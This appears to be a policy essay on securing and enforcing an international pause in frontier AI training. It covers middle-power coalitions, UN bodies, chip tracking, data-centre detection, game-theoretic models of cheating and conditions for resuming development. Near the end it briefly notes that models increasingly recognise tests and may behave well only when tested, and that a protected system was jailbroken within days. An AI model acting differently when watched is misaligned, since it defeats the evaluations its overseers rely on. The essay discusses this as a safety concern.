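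Beijing might not believe the British institute, since Britain is one of America's closest intelligence partners. According to Christoph, the institute works with testers from Japan, South Korea, the United States and the EU in an international network that develops shared ways to evaluate advanced AI. China isn't in the network. If the members invited Chinese scientists to repeat one of their tests, Beijing would have more reason to trust the results.

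### The Gulf states

The United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar supply AI developers with money and places to build data centres. Abu Dhabi's investment fund MGX has invested in OpenAI and xAI, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has invested in Anthropic. Developers are building a data centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. At the ratio of computing capacity to power that OpenAI disclosed for its own sites, the campus could power about 4.5 million H100-equivalents, more than a fifth of all those sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

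The Gulf governments could refuse the labs further money and land, but the labs can get both elsewhere, such as from the big American cloud companies. The chips in the Gulf also need American export licences, so the US government has more power over the data centres there than the Gulf governments do. The Gulf states also see AI as a source of income for when the world buys less oil, so they seem to have little reason to start a pause.

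The Gulf states matter more once a pause has begun. They have the cheap power, money and installed chips that a lab might want if it were trying to escape an American halt. If they joined the pause, that lab would have few good places to go.

### A coalition of middle powers

According to CTV News' *Carney says G7 no longer runs the world or pretends to*, Carney gave a speech in Davos in January 2026 urging *middle powers* (influential countries that aren't superpowers) to band together. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* applies a much more radical version of this idea to AI.

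The paper argues that the first superpower to build superintelligence might gain so much military power that no other country could resist it. A middle power can ally itself with one of the superpowers racing to build it and hope that the winner respects its sovereignty, a gamble the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager". But this would not prevent the winner from losing control of its AI. The paper therefore proposes that middle powers form a coalition to stop anyone, including the superpowers, from building superintelligence.

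Such a coalition could combine several kinds of pressure:

- *Trade.* Its members could refuse to export chipmaking machines and materials, a power held mainly by the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea.
- *Talent.* They could bar companies on their territory from frontier work and recruit foreign researchers away from the labs. It is much harder for a democracy to forbid its citizens to work in California.
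- *Finance.* Public funds could refuse to buy new shares or bonds from companies that keep racing. Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns a little over 1% of each of the big American technology companies, but selling those shares would only pass them to other investors, without taking any money from the companies.
- *Market access.* They could stop their own companies and public services from buying AI from labs that refuse to pause.

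The earlier game with two developers gives a rough idea of how large a boycott would have to be. With a 20% chance of catastrophe, racing is worth 8 to a developer whose rival pauses and 4 to one whose rival also races. Suppose a boycott reduces these amounts in proportion to the boycotters' share of the world economy, and labs that pause can keep selling as usual:

| Who boycotts labs that race | Share of world economy | Value of racing if the rival pauses | Value of racing if the rival races |
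|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 8 | 4 |
| The EU | 18% | 6.6 | 3.3 |
| The EU, Britain, Japan, India, Canada, Brazil, South Korea and Australia | 36% | 5.1 | 2.6 |
| Everyone except the United States and China | 57% | 3.4 | 1.7 |

Pausing is worth 5 to a developer if its rival pauses and 1.6 if it doesn't. A boycott by the EU alone therefore wouldn't make pausing the better choice, and one by the eight-member coalition would fall just short. If the whole of the rest of the world joined the boycott, a developer would do better to pause when its rival paused, but it would still race against a rival that was racing. The largest possible boycott would turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, and somebody would still have to persuade the two sides to stop together.

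These figures also overstate the coalition's leverage, because they treat the prize as only a share of world sales. The winner might gain military power too, which a boycott cannot take away. If military power made up half the prize, racing alone would still be worth 5.7 under a worldwide boycott, more than pausing.

This is close to the most common objection to the coalition proposal, which is that a superpower expecting superintelligence within a few years would accept almost any economic loss to get there first. The proposal includes harsher measures for that case, up to recognising a right of self-defence against a state that continues development. But France and Britain are the only likely members with nuclear weapons that could reach both superpowers, and it is hard to believe either would threaten the United States over a training run. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments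 could lose the ability to restrain AI, notes that leaders might be unwilling to commit to military action, but argues that those worried enough to stop their own AI development would probably be worried enough to enforce a halt on others. That is plausible for Washington and Beijing but not for countries with no frontier development to stop.

The superpowers could also break up the coalition. The United States could threaten tariffs or withdraw military protection, and offer the first member to leave access to its best models. Poland, which relies on American troops to deter Russia, would find it hard to refuse such an offer. Each defection would weaken the boycott for the remaining members.

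Forethought, a research organisation, prefers a less confrontational strategy. In an essay on how middle powers can protect themselves, it advises them to secure access to American AI, build factories, robots and semiconductors that powerful AI will need, and keep any nuclear deterrents they have. They would then try to ensure that any superintelligence would refuse to crush them. This strategy requires less of the superpowers, but it leaves middle powers exposed if the builders lose control of the superintelligence.

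The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which drafted the US-China treaty, argues that a halt can work without every country taking part. It says the participating countries must control advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. Middle powers have most of the factories but few of the data centres, so they could achieve little more than an embargo by the chip-making states would.

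### What happened when middle powers went ahead anyway

Canada has led an attempt like this before. In October 1996 its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa the next year to sign a ban on anti-personnel landmines. More than 120 did so in December 1997. The United States, Russia and China did not join, but most countries stopped making and selling the mines, and the United States followed much of the treaty for some years.

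The method failed with nuclear weapons. In 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt a treaty banning them, but no nuclear-armed country has signed it. Landmines were cheap weapons that most armies could do without, whereas the nuclear powers think their weapons keep them safe. American and Chinese leaders talk about frontier AI much more as if it were a nuclear weapon than a landmine.

Even so, the Ottawa process is a useful model for the negotiations themselves. Axworthy set a date and invited countries that were willing to go further than the superpowers. Canada is now promoting a Technology Stability Board for AI. Altman suggested a forum for setting standards at the G7 summit in June 2026, and Carney compared it to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators (Hemmadi, 2026). On 3 December Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the need for a global safety board was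 urgent (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*).

The Financial Stability Board is a partly encouraging precedent. It has no legal power over banks, but its members run the central banks and finance ministries that do, and China has been a member from the start. The G7 discussion, by contrast, was about common standards for democracies. A similar board for AI that excluded China could agree on how to test models, but it couldn't negotiate a pause with China, whose absence is the main American excuse for not pausing.

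Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* (2026) also recommends involving governments and civil society, since the companies would otherwise write their own standards.

### What the United Nations can do

The UN has nearly every country as a member, and three of its tools could bear on a pause.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts summarise research for governments each year. The panel doesn't cover military uses or recommend particular policies. When the Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026, the United States was one of only two countries to vote against them.

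The panel could help if it agreed on how close AI is to escaping human control. A finding supported by both American and Chinese scientists would be harder to dismiss as propaganda than a lab's own warning. But shared evidence may not lead to much action. The UN's climate panel published its first assessment in 1990 and governments signed a climate treaty two years later, yet emissions kept growing for decades.

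The same resolution set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The Dialogue gives small countries a voice, and China insists on the UN as the main channel for AI. But *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the United States and China attended that summer's AI meetings with increasingly different aims. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted one AI resolution proposed by the United States and another proposed by China, both without a vote. Neither asked anyone to pause AI development, and Assembly resolutions don't legally bind governments.

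The Security Council can issue binding orders and impose sanctions. Finke notes that agreements on AI could, like other treaties, refer violations to it. But the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto its decisions. If American labs broke a pause, the United States could block any penalty, and China could do the same for Chinese labs.

The Security Council would be much more useful if the United States and China had already agreed to a pause. In 2004 it ordered every country to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists. A similar resolution could require all countries to forbid large training runs, without the delay of getting nearly 200 countries to ratify a treaty. Russia could still veto the resolution, and might ask for something in return for not doing so.

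### A new agency on the nuclear model

People who want international inspection of AI often propose an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries aren't secretly diverting nuclear material to weapons.

President Eisenhower proposed the International Atomic Energy Agency to the General Assembly in December 1953, and it began work in July 1957. An AI agency that took as long from December 2026 would open in the summer of 2030. The IAEA's founders also made sure that it couldn't start without key countries, by requiring eighteen states to ratify its statute, including at least three of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada.

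The IAEA's inspectors mostly work in countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty choose which of their civilian sites to open to inspection. An AI agency on the same terms would inspect data centres in Brazil and Kenya while the largest ones, in Tennessee and Inner Mongolia, were exempt. To monitor a pause, it would have to start with the United States and China.

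Other governments could draft the agency's rules, train its inspectors and offer it a headquarters, which would save time later. But the agency couldn't enter an American or Chinese data centre without that country's permission. Even some campaigners for a global body concentrate on the White House. Rufo Guerreschi's Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI wants an AI treaty led by the United States and China, and Guerreschi says the coalition privately targets people who might persuade Trump, including JD Vance, Altman and Elon Musk.

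### Conveners, witnesses and followers

| | Authority over developers | Leverage over others | Ability to verify | Staying power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Over releases in Europe, not over training elsewhere | Moderate: a large market, but exposed to American retaliation | Can demand documents and evaluate models | Good: laws are slow to change |
| Britain | Could bind DeepMind's London staff by law | Little | Good at testing models, by invitation | Uncertain: depends on one government |
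| Gulf states | Over local data centres | Little: American chips and replaceable money | Could open their sites | Good if rulers stay interested |
| Middle-power coalition | Almost none over frontier labs | Strong only if nearly everyone joins | Good outside the two superpowers | Poor: members can be picked off |
| United Nations | None without the Security Council | None against a veto | Could publish shared evidence | Good for institutions, poor for enforcement |

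None of these actors passes both of the first two tests, so they are unlikely to initiate a pause. Britain or Canada could convene the talks. Britain is better placed in 2027, because it will preside over the G20, which includes both the United States and China. It could circulate the text of a short trial pause before the summit, so that the American and Chinese leaders have something specific to accept or reject.

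Testing bodies and the UN panel could provide evidence that both sides use. They would have the most influence before a crisis, because governments that have already agreed on a test will find it harder to dispute the result when one of their own models fails.

The EU and the Gulf states would matter most as followers of a US-China pause. *The Closing Window* envisages the United States and China making an agreement and each bringing in its allies, but warns that this gets harder as AI development spreads to more countries. That is a good reason for followers to prepare early. The EU took three years to pass the AI Act. If it waited for a US-China pause before starting on a matching law, European companies could spend those years training models that other countries had agreed not to build. The EU could instead pass a law now that takes effect only when the United States and China both pause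 development.

The European Union has renewed its push for a global AI pact through the G7, the G20 and the UN, partly because the Democrats' victory in both chambers of Congress in November weakened Trump, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). A Congress more worried about AI might welcome a global pact, but it would need Trump's signature to make an American halt law.

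## What keeps a pause in place once it has begun

After the United States and China stop training larger models, each government has to decide month after month whether to continue the pause. It needs to believe that the other side has stopped too and that it would discover cheating in time to respond. It also has to accept the losses from pausing while companies lobby to resume training and elections bring in officials who never agreed to the pause.

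### Counting and inspecting chips

To verify a pause, each government would first require owners of AI chips to register how many they have and where, and to report every sale or move. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think governments could set up such a registry in less than a year. Inspectors could check its entries, but it wouldn't reveal chips that nobody declared.

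Many AI chips could be unaccounted for. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from Epoch AI's estimate that chipmakers had sold 20.2 million H100-equivalents, of which known companies own 15.7 million. Investigators could probably trace much of the rest, but around a million would still have no known owner. Sales records from Nvidia and Huawei would help trace them, and the US and Chinese governments could order the companies to hand over the records.

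Inspectors would then visit the declared sites, install cameras and check the serial numbers of a random sample of chips. They don't need to check many. If an owner has secretly removed 1% of the chips from a large site, a sample of 300 will include at least one missing chip with a probability of

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

None of this needs new technology, but each country would have to let in the other's inspectors, including to sites that nobody had declared. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member country, which can't refuse. No member has ever used this right, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), so including it in a treaty may not be enough.

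Chips could eventually report their location. Servers around the world would send a chip a signal and time its reply, which takes longer the farther the chip is from the server. The chip would prove its identity with a secret key, so a cheat who extracted the key could have a different machine answer. Scher and Thiergart expect it to take at least two years to develop a version secure enough to resist a government.

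### Finding hidden data centres

A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use less power at night. Electricity companies could search their records for this pattern to find such sites. Bitcoin mines and smelters show it too, so the records can only be used to choose places to inspect. In China, state-owned grid companies hold these records, and a foreign government would need Beijing's help to see them.

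Satellites can be used to look for data centres without anyone's permission. A large data centre can be recognised by its cooling equipment, but smaller ones look ordinary. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test in which software searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all the smaller ones.

The table compares how visible a hidden site would be with how long it would need to repeat two past training runs, if its chips ran at 40% of their peak speed:

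| H100s at the site | What is visible from outside | Time to repeat GPT-4's training | Time to repeat Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Very large cooling plant | 6 days | 5 months |
| 10,000 | Cooling towers too big for the building | 2 months | 4 years |
| 1,000 | Chillers like a hospital's | 20 months | 40 years |
| 100 | A 12-metre container | 17 years | 400 years |

For now, sites that are too small to find are also too small to train a frontier model. But a government that tried hard might hide a site with 10,000 chips or more, and Koopmanschap and Barten can't completely rule out a hidden site with 100,000. Researchers are also getting better at splitting one training run between distant data centres, so several small sites could do the work of a big one.

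### Tracking new chips

Tracking chips from the factory is more reliable than searching for the buildings that house them. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, according to Scher and Thiergart. Inspectors there could record each chip and follow it through packaging and shipping to a monitored data centre. They would need access from Taiwan and South Korea, where most of the important plants are, and from China for SMIC's plants.

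Tracking would catch new chips that disappeared on the way to a data centre, but not those that smugglers had already delivered. A secret factory is a smaller worry, because Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could currently hide one capable of making frontier chips. If tracking failed, governments could halt chip production until it worked.

### Checking what the chips are doing

During a pause in training, labs would keep using their chips to answer customers' questions, so inspectors would have to distinguish this permitted work from forbidden training on the same machines.

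Software can try to detect forbidden training from a chip's power use and network traffic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports 95% accuracy in data centres whose owners cooperated. Even at that accuracy, most of the jobs flagged would be innocent if forbidden training is rare. If inspectors check 1,000 jobs, ten of which are forbidden training, and the software misjudges 5% of each kind, it will catch nine or ten of the forbidden jobs but also flag about 50 innocent ones. Nobody has properly tested the software against a lab that disguises its training. Running the training just 20% slower might be enough to make it look like the ordinary work of serving customers.

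A physical limit would be harder to get around. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data, while a chip answering a customer only has to send out text. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The data centre could still serve customers but would be nearly useless for a large training run. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any of the lab's code. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the most promising methods if governments need something soon. However, it would interfere with generating images and video, and a training method that exchanged less data could defeat it.

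Labs could also log every computing job, and inspectors could rerun a random sample in a separate data centre. Mismatched results would expose a false log. But the labs would have to hand over their code and parameters, and there is no data centre that both the US and Chinese governments would trust with them.

The best tool would be a chip that counts its own operations in a way no one can falsify. Ansari finds that the hardware most needed for treaties is also the least developed. Chip companies would need 18 months to four years to design such meters, and it would take about four more years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If they started in 2027, the meters would be widespread in 2032 at the earliest. Engineers could probably design a sealed box with a monitoring processor in less than two years and fit it around existing chips. American and Chinese engineers would both have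 to examine the design, since each side would suspect the other of building in a back door.

If inspectors still couldn't tell what a group of chips was doing, they could insist that the owner switch it off. This would be expensive but easy to check.

### Whistleblowers and spies

People inside a secret AI project can reveal it no matter how well its building is hidden. Scher compares 28 ways to verify limits on AI research and judges whistleblowers and intelligence agencies the most effective against covert projects. Governments could offer informants money and asylum for their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A reward for exposing a secret AI project could reasonably be much larger.

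Inspectors could also interview known researchers, but a small, loyal team may have no informants, and a Chinese engineer would risk far more by talking than an American engineer with a lawyer.

Intelligence agencies can intercept messages, follow payments and recruit sources without waiting for someone to come forward. The United States and China can both do this on a large scale, and Britain could help check what the United States finds. Cold War arms treaties forbade each side from interfering with the other's satellites and similar monitoring, and an AI agreement could include the same rule. The evidence may be hard to use, though, because an agency that learned of a hidden data centre from a spy might be unwilling to show China how it knew.

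### How compute growth shortens the warning

Detecting a secret programme only helps if the other side still has time to respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the study of a pause between a leader and a follower, Gan calculates how much time the other side has.

The model measures capability on a scale from 0, where AI can do all machine learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower makes progress through its own research and by picking up ideas from the leader. If its own research adds *a* to its capability each month, and it closes a fraction *δ* of the gap *G* by copying, its monthly progress is

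*a* + *δG*.

If the leader stops and the follower secretly continues, the follower catches up after

*T* = (1/*δ*) × ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) months.

In Gan's main example, the follower starts six months behind and needs 12 months.

This formula treats the follower's own research speed as constant, but in the full model it rises as compute grows. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so *a* doubles every year. The gap stays the same during an honest pause, but a country that started cheating later would have more chips, so it would catch up faster. The catch-up time is 12 months if cheating starts when the pause does, 8.6 months if it starts a year later, and 5.7 months if it starts two years later.

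Gan then asks how much monitoring would deter cheating. A joint pause is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful secret advance 3.2 and an open race 1.0. A cheat that gets caught in time ends up in the race. If inspectors would find a secret programme at an average rate of *m* times a month, the chance of escaping them for *T* months is e^(−*mT*). Cheating doesn't pay when

3.2 × e^(−*mT*) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−*mT*)) ≤ 2.5,

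which works out as *mT* ≥ 0.383. Monitoring costs each country 27*m*. A pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will pay more than that.

| Months into the pause | Catch-up time in months | Monitoring needed (*m*) | Cost of monitoring | Value of the pause after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
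| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

The pause is worth keeping until month 18.9, when the catch-up time has fallen to 6.9 months. After two years, both countries would rather race, because the pause is worth less than the 1.0 each would get from racing.

Gan's model poses a serious problem for Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a five-year pause. Continuing Gan's equations to month 58 gives a catch-up time of only about five weeks. Monitoring would have to cost less than a fifth of what Gan assumes for the pause to last that long. Gan finds that the pause could last until month 25.5 if the follower also had to do as much safety research as the leader, because cooperation would then be safer and worth more. That is still less than half of Plan A's five years.

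Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost as illustrations, so month 18.9 is not a reliable basis for planning a treaty. Gan also assumes that overtaking the frozen leader is enough for a decisive victory. In one of Gan's simulations, the follower cheats throughout a three-year pause and overtakes the leader, but the leader resumes on schedule and still reaches the top of the scale first. A government confident that it could recover this way could tolerate weaker monitoring.

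The finding that compute growth shortens the warning is much more robust. It also creates a problem for anyone who wants to offer China chips in return for a pause. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader could catch up in only 4.4 months, and would have to be monitored about 2.7 times as much at the start. That strengthens the case for renting China computing power instead of selling it chips.

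### Would a pause store up a sudden jump?

Some opponents say a pause would only delay the danger and then make it worse, because factories would keep making chips and labs would use them all at once when the pause ended. At recent growth rates, the world's stock of AI chips would grow from 20 million H100-equivalents to about 132 million in two years.

Extra compute doesn't necessarily make the restart more dangerous. In a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan separates the danger of having a powerful model in use from the danger of moving to a stronger one. A lab with more chips moves through the dangerous levels faster, so it spends less time at each. In Gan's example of an 18-month race, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by almost five percentage points even if nobody learns anything about safety. A pause that starts after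 about month 13 raises that chance, because the lab then waits with a dangerous model already in use.

I wouldn't rely on this result, because it assumes that doubling the speed of progress only doubles the monthly danger from moving to stronger models. If safety teams can't keep up with a faster restart, the danger could rise by much more.

Governments can also limit the growth of compute. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes production quotas for chips, which are feasible because so few factories make them. If factories held production at the first year's rate, the world would have about 84 million H100-equivalents after two years instead of 132 million. If they stopped production, there would be no stockpile of chips to release.

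A cap on chips would also slow or stop the loss of warning time in Gan's model. By the same equations, halving the growth rate of compute would let the pause in the main example last roughly three years, and with no growth the catch-up time would stay at a year or more. The cap would have to cover Huawei as well as Nvidia, or China would accumulate chips while America's stock stayed the same. Chipmakers would lose a great deal of money, so governments may accept a pause on training long before they accept a cap on chips, but a long pause looks very hard to sustain without a cap.

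### Better algorithms and models already released

A cap on chips doesn't stop people from finding better ways to use them. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, it falls by a factor of 81 in four years. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s, which would take 40 years to match Grok 4 with today's methods, could then do it in about six months. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

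Governments would have to keep lowering the limit on training compute. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that experts lower it whenever a model reaches a known level of ability with less compute than before. But a lower limit requires inspectors to find smaller sites, which are the hardest for them to detect.

The alternative is to restrict the research itself. Small experiments are nearly impossible to detect. Scher cites a study of two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers needed fewer than eight H100s for about half of the innovations behind them. But a secret team would still want a large data centre to turn its ideas into a frontier model, and inspectors could catch it at that point by checking the training code at declared sites for unpublished methods. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut the effort going into it to 1–10% of its previous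 level. That estimate is speculative, but the threat of prison would presumably deter most researchers.

Open-weight models already released are another weakness, since nobody can recall them when a pause begins. The worst case is a downloadable model that can do AI research on its own. A hidden data centre could use it to continue research with almost no human researchers, leaving almost nobody who could be interviewed or blow the whistle. Governments that want the option of a long pause should prohibit the open release of such models before anyone builds one, even if they aren't ready to stop training.

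### Changes of government and pressure from investors

A new government may not support its predecessor's agreement. The United States left the Paris climate agreement, rejoined it and then left again. In 2002 it withdrew from a treaty with Moscow that limited missile defences, although that treaty had no end date. An AI agreement can't prevent withdrawal, but it can require notice. Finke recommends four months, based on how quickly a developer could build a frontier data centre. The notice would give other countries time to prepare and the withdrawing government time to change its mind.

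Investors would press for an earlier restart because they would feel the losses first. Gan's companion paper considers a lab that puts all its compute into safety research for seven and a half months, then develops at its original pace using a smaller share of a larger stock of chips. Its customers would lose about half the value of AI services over two years but only about 4% over five. A company with debts due next year can't wait five years for the proportional loss to shrink. An ordinary pause on training would hurt less because labs could keep selling their existing models.

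Countries outside the agreement add to the pressure to end a pause, especially if one of them is buying chips and approaching the capability level at which members stopped. The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues provides for sanctions and, if those fail, disruption, but it leaves existing chips in place, so a country that defied it could move fairly quickly. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade to rebuild, but customers would lose the AI services they already use.

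### Punishing a violator

The obvious response to cheating is to start racing again. In Gan's main example, which assumes that a race between the two carries a 40% chance of catastrophe, the threat to do so is believable because a leader that discovers cheating gets a payoff of 1.0 from racing and only 0.6 from continuing to wait. In another scenario the chance of catastrophe is 80%, and the leader would rather tolerate the cheating than race. A follower that knew this would have little to fear from cheating. The threat becomes believable in that scenario only after about six months of safety research has made a race less dangerous.

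The fear that makes countries want a pause can also make it harder to enforce, because they may be unwilling to punish a cheat by resuming training themselves. Penalties that don't require anyone to resume training would help. The other members could cut off the cheat's rented compute, stop selling it chips, and impose sanctions on the companies and officials involved. Finke mentions a stronger idea, in which countries hold digital keys to each other's AI infrastructure and can shut it down by withholding them. Nobody has built such a system, and the American and Chinese militaries would strongly oppose it.

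The United States and China would have unequal means of penalizing each other for breaking the pause. The United States could cut China off from most advanced chips, while China would mainly have to withhold rare earths and resume its own development. This is another reason for the chip-making states to promise beforehand to refuse chips to any violator, American or Chinese.

Governments also have to act quickly. In Gan's example, a follower that starts cheating a year into the pause catches up in 8.6 months, so discovering the cheating after ten months is too late. Even if inspectors find it earlier, a two-month delay in responding means the pause stops being workable after 10.9 months instead of 18.9. The agreement should therefore set the penalties in advance, and each country should be free to impose them without a vote that the cheating country could veto. A late report might lead to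 extra inspections, while if a data centre were hidden, its owner's country would lose its chip supplies. Without smaller penalties, governments would have to choose between ignoring a minor breach and ending the pause over it.

### Deciding when to resume

Finke examined eight earlier agreements, including nuclear treaties and the Paris agreement, and found that none set out conditions for ending the agreement once it had succeeded. Most had a time limit or let members withdraw. An AI pause needs such conditions because its purpose is to give people time to make further development safe.

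Finke recommends a five-year agreement that creates a new organisation to work out the conditions for resuming development. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society, and the member countries would then have to accept them. If the countries couldn't agree after five years, they could extend the pause by two years or let it end.

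This gives governments the final decision, which they would surely demand, but it also lets a country that wants to race reject every proposal until the agreement expires. The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues has the opposite weakness, since either superpower could block a restart. One compromise would be to keep the limits for six months after a failed vote and then vote again. Countries would gain less by obstructing, and none would be stuck for long.

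Evidence is a harder problem. A lack of accidents during the pause wouldn't show that more powerful models were safe, because nobody would be building them. Tests can mislead too. Finke describes a protected AI system that testers attacked for a total of 3,000 hours without getting harmful answers to all ten of their test requests. When its developers opened the test to the public, several people succeeded within five days. Models are also getting better at recognising tests, as Scher notes, so good behaviour in a test may not continue afterwards.

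Scher and colleagues want the safety field to have a record of solving the problems it sets itself over several years, and experts to broadly agree that its methods would work on superintelligence. This standard is sensible but vague. The organisation could make it more precise by listing specific results, such as explaining why a model gave a dangerous answer and predicting when it would do so again. Both American and Chinese scientists should have to reproduce these results, because a favourable verdict will be worth billions of dollars to the labs.

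The two countries would also need the same safety rules after the restart. In Gan's simulations, a two-year joint pause with safety research leaves a 7% chance of catastrophe if the first country to finish can end the danger from the other. The chance is 79% if the other country carries on with weaker safety practices.

Finke would raise the training limit gradually instead of removing it. Labs could train slightly larger models, let inspectors test them and then ask for another increase. If a test went badly, everyone could stay at the current limit, which would be much easier than persuading them all to stop again. Raising the limit gradually would also stop labs from using all their stored chips at once, unless the agreement had already collapsed.
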